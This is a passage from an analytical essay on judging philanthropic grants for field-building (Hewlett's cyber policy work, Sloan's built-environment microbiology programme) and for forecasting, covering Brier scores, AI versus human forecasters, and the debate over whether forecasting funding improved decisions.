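Hewlett then returned to related subjects sooner than its grantees might have expected. In February 2026 it announced $10 million in exploratory grants on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Hewlett Foundation's *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) lists the Carnegie Endowment and Georgetown University among the recipients. Carnegie was one of the main think tanks in the Cyber Initiative, and Georgetown is home to another. In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a programme that aims to give $100 million by 2031, with a former director of the Cyber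 Initiative leading its start-up phase. Although the new money doesn't continue the old grants, it makes it harder to tell whether those institutions could have managed without Hewlett.

### Sloan and the microbes in buildings

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding research on microbes in homes, offices, vehicles and water systems in 2004. Microbiologists had new DNA sequencing tools but seldom used them indoors, and engineers who studied buildings paid little attention to living things. Over 15 years, Sloan spent about $51 million on grants of $3,500 to $2.5 million. The foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* lists goals including training young researchers, agreeing on methods, attracting federal money and building a network that would outlast the programme.

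Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community*, tested whether such a network had formed. They identified the researchers who wrote 307 usable Sloan-funded publications. For comparison, they took 698 prolific authors who had published in the same journals but had not taken part in the programme. They used about 85,000 papers that the two groups had published since 1999 to map who had written with whom.

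Two of their measures need a short explanation. Density is the share of all possible pairs of authors who have written a paper together:

Density = pairs who have collaborated / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Here n is the number of authors. Five authors form ten possible pairs, so if four pairs have collaborated, the density is 40%. Transitivity is the probability that two authors who have both written with a third author have also written with each other.

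| Measure | Sloan-funded authors | Comparison authors |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the network | Just over 400 | 698 |
| Separate groups with no coauthors in common, by the end | Fewer than 5 | 15 to 20 |
| Density | About 10% from 2012, then slightly lower | Below about 2.5% |
| Transitivity | Nearly 90% in 2012, then lower | About 50% by 2018 |

At a density of 10%, a member of a 400-person network has written with about 40 of the others, compared with about 17 for a member of the comparison network, at 2.5%. Both communities became more connected over time, but the Sloan-funded one did so faster and more thoroughly. This comparison is better evidence than Hewlett's evaluators had, because it accounts for the fact that researchers tend to gain coauthors as they get older and as science becomes more collaborative.

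The comparison still favours Sloan, since Hicks and colleagues placed people in the Sloan group because they had written Sloan-funded papers, often together. One paper with 20 authors creates 190 collaborating pairs and a transitivity of 100% among them, even if they never work together again. The comparison authors had in common only that they published in the same set of journals, and some of them, including a few neuroscientists and writers of news articles, did not study related subjects.

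The timing also makes it unclear how much Sloan's grants did to form the community. Hicks and colleagues date its formation to about 2008 to 2010, allowing two to three years for papers to appear. But the number of new research grants rose sharply only from 2011, and the number of active grants peaked in 2014. Small early grants may have been enough to bring people together, in which case much of the later money paid for research rather than for building a community. Or Sloan may have chosen researchers who were already beginning to collaborate, as some were before 2004.

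The analysis could not show whether Sloan achieved its central aim of getting microbiologists and building scientists to work together. The evaluators asked 80 funded researchers to describe their disciplines, but only 30 replied, and their answers did not help to classify the rest. *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* (2019), a microBEnet blog post about the study, describes many more such collaborations, but this is only the team's impression. The team was also not independent, because microBEnet was a Sloan-funded website and the evaluators' university had received seven of the programme's grants.

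Sloan gave microBEnet a final grant through 2019, and the site's team planned to use part of it to prepare for the end of Sloan's funding. Other funders showed some interest. NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation joined Sloan in sponsoring a National Academies study of the subject, but that was a much smaller commitment than a lasting federal research budget.

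The network data end in 2018, before the last grants ended. An evaluator could repeat the analysis using only papers published since 2020. If the same people were still writing together, and newcomers were joining them with money from other sources, Sloan would have a much stronger claim to have built a lasting field.

### Why successful fields are a biased sample

Historians write about fields that became important, and foundations like to describe their successes. Suppose foundations try to build 100 fields, fund fellowships in 80 of them, and succeed in 10% of cases whether or not they fund fellowships. Eight of the ten successful fields will have had fellowships, and so will 72 of the 90 failures. Someone who reads only about the successes may conclude that fellowships work, because they can't see that the failed fields had them just as often.

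Muehlhauser included two fields that had barely grown, which reduces the bias toward successes. But he also chose cases partly because they had good sources, and a field that disappeared after five years is unlikely to have a published history. Funders therefore can't infer from his finding that the obvious methods "often work" how often they do. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) is less encouraging and concludes that few efforts to solve social problems by building fields have achieved impact at scale.

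Foundations could correct some of this bias by publishing disappointing results. Hewlett also tried to build a field around digital disinformation. *Combatting Digital Disinformation*, an evaluation of that work, found no support for the assumption that a single field was possible or desirable. It describes an apparent split, which more conferences might not have closed, between scholars who treat disinformation as a technical problem and those who consider it inseparable from equity and power.

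A field may also grow for reasons unrelated to its donors. If the number of papers on a subject rises from 100 to 400 a year while papers on similar subjects double, there are about 200 more than that trend would predict. A funder could probably claim credit for those 200 at most, and some of them may have appeared anyway, because foundations look for subjects that are about to become important. This problem is severe in AI safety, where the rapid spread of AI would have attracted researchers, journalists and governments even without foundation funding.

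A field can grow without making much more progress. If it doubles from 100 researchers to 200 and its useful results rise from 20 a year to 25, output per researcher has fallen, and the money might have done more good elsewhere. In cyber policy, universities trained more graduates while demand for them stayed low, so a count of graduates would have overstated the field's gains. Mistaken ideas can also spread as quickly as good ones in a closely connected community.

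People may also disagree about whether a field's influence was good. Bioethicists made American medicine more cautious about new treatments, and Muehlhauser notes that scholars still debate whether the change was an improvement. A funder can't settle such disputes by counting researchers, but it could ask independent experts at the start to list the ten questions they most want answered, then check ten years later how many have answers and whether anyone uses those answers.

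## Forecasting grants and the measurement of accuracy

A funder may wait ten years to find out whether it helped to build a field, but it can score a forecast as soon as the outcome is known. Anyone who has the forecast and the outcome will calculate the same score, without needing to trust the forecaster. Courses and fellowships produce no comparable figure. However, the score does not measure whether anyone used the forecast to make a better decision.

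### What a forecasting grant buys

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate programme in early 2024, with two full-time staff. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that the team was still unsure which kinds of project were most promising and would probably fund several. The programme funded platforms, tournaments, research on methods, AI forecasting tools and efforts to get forecasts used in important decisions. Coefficient Giving closed it in March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants.

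All of these need well-written questions. Nobody can score "Will OpenAI go public soon?", because people could disagree about what counts as "soon". Metaculus, a website where people post and compare forecasts, instead asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March 2026.

Three projects of the Forecasting Research Institute show how differently such money can be used.

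| | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public at launch | AI systems, with superforecasters and the public for comparison |
| Questions | 172, on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics | A new set each month, on AI | New rounds drawn from prediction markets and databases |
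| Dates | June to October 2022 | Since June 2025 | Continuous; superforecasters last took part in 2024 |

The institute ran the tournament partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well held different views about long-term risks.

LEAP works more like a repeated survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, has answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Across all questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and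 the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute repeated a question from the first to see how the panel's forecasts had changed.

Software generates many of ForecastBench's questions by applying templates to data such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Epoch AI points out that no model can have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

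### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.16.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
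|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring makes confident mistakes costly. It also gives forecasters a reason to say what they really think. If events of some kind happen with probability p, and a forecaster always gives them probability q, the average score is:

Average score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster of coin tosses averages 0.25. A careless forecaster who gives 5% to events that happen 1% of the time averages about 0.012, which looks more than 20 times better only because the questions are easier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the extreme example of someone who has a perfect record predicting that the sun will rise. A funder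 therefore learns little from a grantee's average score unless other forecasters answered the same questions.

Forecasters also need good calibration, which means that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.25. Another gives 80% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 happen. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.16.

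A funder should also compare forecasters with a baseline that takes almost no effort, such as assuming that nothing will change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

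The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. On questions like these, a funder would do better to pay for a group's median forecast than for one expert's opinion, but should first check whether a simple trend would be enough.

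### What the scores can't settle

Three years after the tournament, 134 of its questions were still unresolved, and the next batch will not resolve until 2030. Coefficient's largest grant to the institute lasts three years, so whoever decides on its renewal can score only short-term forecasts. The institute found that correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so those scores don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

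Scoring long-term questions as they resolve can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If mathematicians confirm the solution, LEAP's 60% forecast for 2040 will score 0.16, probably long before the deadline. If AI had made no progress on these problems, the panel would have to wait until 2040 for a score. An evaluator who scores only the resolved "by 2040" questions in 2026 will therefore see only events that came early, which favors forecasters who expected fast progress. Asking about the same event by 2027, 2030 and 2040 would reduce this bias, because some deadlines would pass without the event.

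Conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, often can't be scored. If a funder asks about the effects of 100 different AI bills, each with a 10% chance of becoming law, about 90 of the forecasts will be impossible to check. Even when a bill passes, the funder can't observe its effect, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead readers about cause and effect. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue. A forecaster could rightly expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, without thinking that they would cause it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both results.

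Accuracy is even harder to measure for forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening this year and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. Both scores look excellent, although a tenfold difference in risk could change what a funder should support. Waiting longer helps only slowly. Even if the true risk were 10% a year, there would be a 12% chance of 20 years without a disaster. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

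### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

The tournament's forecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
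| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters came closer than the experts on that question. The two groups were similarly accurate overall, which obscures the experts' clear lead on these AI questions, the ones that matter most to an AI safety funder.

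Newer forecasts have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
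| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

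He scored these forecasts in October, more than two months before most of them were due. This favours the optimists, because low forecasts had already failed while high ones still had time to come true. For example, his own forecast that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But the early scoring can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

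Forecasters did better in an earlier survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on two other tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so the choice of forecasters clearly mattered.

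Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

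Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for the general underestimate. The first is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little. This works well for elections and wars but may fail for AI, where projecting forward the gains from larger models and more computing power has worked better. The second is that progress on different tests tends to speed up together, so many misses could be one mistake counted repeatedly.

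If the second explanation is right, funders need to be careful about which forecasters they now trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has said he was underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks, and the institute is using LEAP to identify the best forecasters of AI. But someone who always expects fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast. To distinguish skill from optimism, the institute would also need questions on which the optimists were wrong, such as those on AI's economic effects.

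### AI systems against top human forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus (2026) compares the two in its *FutureEval* tournaments and gives developers $175,000 a year in prizes. A team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros), whose forecasts the bots can't see. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

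| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The Pros no longer have the large lead they held in 2025, but the results don't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

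The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition that ended in September 2026. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 developing the winning bot. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck plays a large part in a single cup.

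Results from ForecastBench are similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often need more judgement than questions about data. Matching a median is harder than matching one forecaster, because combining forecasts usually improves them.

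Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus doesn't need such an estimate because it gives people and AI systems the same questions, and its results are also close to a draw.

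ForecastBench gives both human and AI forecasters the current market price for each market question, so they could match the market by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and found that 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. A funder that wants a forecast on a question with an active market may therefore gain little by paying for Cassi's system or superforecasters.

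### What cheap AI forecasts do to the case for human ones

A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system, made by FutureSearch, produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Having the human forecast would hardly have changed anyone's decision, although the agreement between the three doesn't show that they are right.

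At those prices, 500 short-term forecasts would cost about $5 million from people and $4,000 from an AI system. Human forecasters would have to be much more accurate than the AI system to justify the difference, and on short-term questions they no longer are. A funder could instead buy all 500 forecasts from an AI system and pay superforecasters to repeat 25 of them as a check, for a total of about $250,000.

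Adding more bots doesn't automatically improve forecasts, however. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten. Someone still has to identify the good systems, and regular tournaments do that for a fairly small sum in prizes.

Donors also have less reason to pay for AI forecasting tools. Four start-ups in the September cup had raised more than $15 million between them, and one developer reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Companies will probably keep improving AI forecasts of elections and share prices whether or not a charity pays. They have less reason to test forecasts about AI risk, because a correct answer may not make anyone money.

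Human forecasters may still be worth paying where AI systems are weak or untested. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. People and AI may also forecast better together. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a study of 991 people in which help from an older language model made forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

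Cheap forecasts from AI models can't replace LEAP's record of what economists, computer scientists and policy specialists believe. That record can be useful even when the experts are wrong. For example, it shows that most of them expect much slower change than the heads of AI companies do. A funder that wants to know what experts think should judge the panel as a survey, by whom it recruits and how many keep answering, rather than by its Brier score.

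AI systems might eventually help with long-term questions too. Researchers could build a model that knows nothing after a certain year, ask it about the following decades and score its answers immediately. They would have to keep all later information out of its training data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment in which models asked to pretend not to know what had happened had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know.

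## Whether forecasts change decisions

A Brier score measures how accurate a forecast was, but a funder that wants to reduce the risk from AI also needs to know whether anyone used the forecast. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning something, so even a perfect forecast has no value in this sense if everyone ignores it.

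### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that fully prevents a $40 million loss. The loss has a 20% chance of happening, so the company expects to lose $8 million without the safeguard and would not buy it. It could ask for a forecast before deciding. The forecast has a 30% chance of raising the company's estimate of the probability of the loss to 50%, and a 70% chance of lowering it to about 7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates have to average 20%, because otherwise the company should already have changed its estimate.

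| | No forecast | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of about 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting this forecast | – | 30% | 70% |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $8M | $20M | $2.9M |
| Better choice | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Gain from having the forecast | – | $10M | $0 |

Only the higher forecast changes what the company should do. It would then spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. The general rule for a case like this is:

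Value of a forecast = chance that it justifies a new decision × gain from that decision × chance that someone acts on it

The forecast is worth 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, if the company is certain to act on it, but only $0.3 million if there is a 10% chance that anyone acts.

A perfect forecaster, who always knew whether the loss was coming, could save the company $30 million in 20% of cases. That is worth $6 million if the company is certain to act on the forecast, and $0.6 million if the chance that it acts is 10%. Perfect accuracy would therefore only double the forecast's value, whereas raising the chance of action from 10% to 50% would multiply it by five.

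Small changes in probability usually have no value because they don't change the decision. If a safeguard is worth buying only once the risk exceeds 25%, a forecast that moves the estimate from 20% to 24% gives no reason to buy it. In an often-quoted passage of the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, argues that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were decisions worth trillions of dollars, so forecasting the results of such strategies one percentage point better would be worth tens of billions. This overlooks that the better forecast would be worth that much only if leaders who saw it sometimes chose differently.

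Even if the forecast is worth only $0.3 million, that is 30 times the $10,000 a company might pay a team of superforecasters for it. But few questions on forecasting platforms are tied to a decision this large. If a funder buys 1,000 forecasts at that price, for a total of $10 million, about 33 of them have to be worth $0.3 million each to cover the cost, assuming nobody uses the rest.

### Coefficient's forecasting programme

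Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015, and its AI governance team later handled them. The largest early grants went to three organisations. A University of Maryland laboratory received about $8 million for two platforms meant to answer policymakers' questions. The platform Metaculus received $5.5 million in 2022 and $3 million later. The Forecasting Research Institute received about $6.6 million in all.

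Benjamin Tereick joined Open Philanthropy in August 2023 to lead its forecasting work, which was its own focus area by January 2024. Tereick described the main goal as improving high-stakes decisions, both by persuading decision-makers to use forecasting and by supplying forecasts that might influence them. The team also ran forecasting services for Open Philanthropy's grantmakers.

Many readers of the Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable money. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants looked much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He found the public evidence of the platforms' impact "underwhelming" and doubted that private influence made up for it.

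Tereick replied that forecasting had received only about 1% of the funder's spending. He agreed that it had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier, but thought it might be underused because no single organisation wanted to pay to work out how to do it well. He wrote that if forecasting turned out to be a successful focus area in five to ten years, hard thinking about its value to decision-makers would probably have been crucial.

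Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, by one reader's count. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for using AI to improve forecasting and decisions, but it closed the fund on 30 March 2026. It gives no reason for the closure and says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, reported in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant related to the fund would not be renewed.

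One reader expected the other funds to judge forecasting grants by the same criteria as their other grants. A forecasting panel would then compete for funding with, say, a test of whether models can help build weapons. Forecasting grants may still be substantial, since even a critic who welcomed the closure expected Coefficient to give at least $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

### The dispute over results

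That critic, Marcus Abramovitch, published his case about four weeks after the fund closed. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argues that donors linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. He contrasts this with the results of other causes, such as hens freed from cages, lives saved by bed nets, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. He accepts that a donor who practises hits-based giving might reasonably have tried forecasting, but says such a donor also has to stop funding it if it doesn't produce hits.

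He also objects to how donors divided the money, most of which went to platforms and tools. If forecasts were very useful, he argues, people would mostly pay teams to answer important questions. He thinks donors began with a method they liked and then looked for problems for it to solve, and that forecasting survives partly because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

Abramovitch's total is hard to check because his post gives only rough amounts for each recipient. The Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts, denied that it had received millions. Abramovitch said he had added up totals from Coefficient's spreadsheets, and he promised a correction.

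| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $100M | All forecasting money from donors linked to effective altruism | Abramovitch's own total |
| About $50M over nearly ten years | Coefficient's forecasting grants | A defender of forecasting |
| About $33M | The early grants above, plus $10.1M for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 | Published grant amounts |
| $15.9M | Coefficient's Forecasting Fund in 2025 | A reader's count |
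| Perhaps $10M a year | Forecasting about AI and the long-term future, including groups such as METR | A reader's rough estimate |

These figures don't necessarily conflict. Abramovitch includes investments in Manifold, a prediction market that Coefficient says it did not fund, while the last estimate includes a group that tests AI models. Adding Epoch AI's $68 million renewal to the published grants would bring their total to about $101 million, but Epoch mostly measures AI progress rather than forecasting it.

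At $3 million per decision, as in the safeguard example, $33 million of grants would need to have improved 11 decisions, and $100 million about 33. Neither number is unreasonable for organisations that advise governments and AI companies, so the total matters less than it might seem. But Abramovitch complains that nobody has publicly shown even a few improved decisions.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to add as their models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior American national security officials and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. He can't publish most of the details of this work, he says, because it is confidential.

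His public evidence is mainly that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND, the *New York Times* and *The Economist* have cited the institute's research. He also says tracking forecasts now will show which experts governments should trust later. For example, economists have great influence over policy on AI and jobs, and a record of their predictions would show whether they deserve that influence.

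Rosenberg describes one case in which the decision and its date are public. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that results on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Its staff told Rosenberg that the tournament had contributed to that decision, and the published call for proposals cites the tournament.

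Here a forecast influenced a grant programme, though it's hard to say how much. Coefficient might have invited the same proposals anyway, since AI researchers could already see that existing tests were becoming too easy for models. Coefficient was also the institute's main funder, and the institute later won $100,000 for its forecasting benchmark from what seems to have been the same call.

Rosenberg concedes that the impact of forecasting research has been far from what he had long hoped, and he is still uncertain whether it will have enough impact in future. He thinks serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, agrees that it is too early to judge, but thinks forecasting has a higher status among effective altruists than the evidence justifies.

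Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Rosenberg's salary depends on forecasting grants, as he acknowledged at the start of his reply, and Founders Pledge has made such grants. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has won tens of thousands of dollars on another market, so he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. But he has publicly criticised this funding since at least 2024, so he also has a reputation as a critic to defend.

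An independent review of the confidential work could settle much of the dispute. Rosenberg's institute already shows its case studies to its funders, but they are judging grants they chose to make. An economist who works on a platform for forecasting research results suggested that organisations pool their unpublished cases and estimate the benefits together. She also offered to describe some of her own privately to an outside observer.

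### Different grants, different evidence

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all forecasting grants alike. The Founders Pledge staff member sorts them into four kinds, each of which needs its own test.

| Purpose of the grant | Example | What a funder could check |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate methods | An experiment on how to combine forecasts | Whether the extra accuracy would change any choice |
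| Wider use | A new public platform | Whether anyone with a decision to make uses it |
| Skills inside institutions | A forecasting team at a think tank | Whether the institution keeps the team when the grant ends |
| Public information | A panel of AI experts | Whether readers can name a plan they changed |

He thinks more money for the first kind would probably be wasted, because he knows of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. He prefers the third kind. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed considered good forecasts a side effect of more valuable work, such as writing useful questions and finding out exactly where colleagues disagreed.

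A former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre similarly argues that the main benefit comes when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. Neither forecast needs to be especially accurate for that to help. A funder looking for a decision that followed the final number could therefore miss the benefit. His organisation sells this kind of help, and he complains that funders preferred to pay for platforms and research.

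People also disagree about what counts as forecasting. In 2024 one commenter guessed that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had moved more charitable money in recent years than any other research. If he is right and the donors moved their money to something better, Abramovitch's strong claim is false. But many of those forecasts came from long reports by a few researchers, whereas most of the disputed funding went to platforms, tournaments and surveys.

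### Forecasting as a way to find talent

Forecasting contests may be useful even if nobody reads the forecasts. One defender of the grants pointed to people who did well at forecasting and then did important work elsewhere. Joel Becker, another former leader on Manifold, went to METR and studied how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and Peter Wildeford started a research organisation. The defender argued that if good people are scarcer than money, a contest that finds a few of them could justify its cost.

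Abramovitch thought these people would probably have succeeded anyway. They were clever and interested in the subject, which would explain both their forecasts and their later careers. The same selection effect makes fellowships' placement rates hard to interpret.

A lawyer offered a better example, saying he could not have begun working with Epoch AI without his Metaculus ranking. The ranking gave an employer evidence of ability that his legal career could not. He went on to co-write a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that this was still a forecasting job, but the lawyer answered that most of the report was data collection and other research.

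A contest is most useful for finding people whose formal qualifications would not get them an interview. To learn how often this happens, a funder could ask employers which of their staff they found through contests and whom they would otherwise have hired. Even if contests often led to such hires, that would justify funding a few contests rather than years of forecasts on hundreds of questions.

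### When a trusted forecast is wrong

The value of information depends on the forecast being informative. Suppose the forecaster in the safeguard example is guessing, and the true risk is 20% whatever the forecast. A company that trusts the forecaster will buy the safeguard 30% of the time, each time paying $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $8 million. The forecast costs it $0.6 million on average. A falsely reassuring forecast can do more damage. If the true risk is 50% and the company would otherwise buy the safeguard, trusting a forecast of 5% would cost it an expected $10 million.

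One critic of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that its advice might have made AI companies' safety policies worse if the companies relied on superforecasters. The median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament gave only about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The critic remembered the figure as 1% and considered even that absurdly low. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with AI companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. That agreement is some reassurance, although both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

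Others worry about forecasts that are too alarming. In a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, Abramovitch predicted that *AI 2027* would make AI safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland shared the worry but was unsure how serious it was. He said some people had begun to take such scenarios more seriously because events had followed *AI 2027* more closely than they expected. He also thought many readers would still give its authors some credit if the main predictions came true a few years late.

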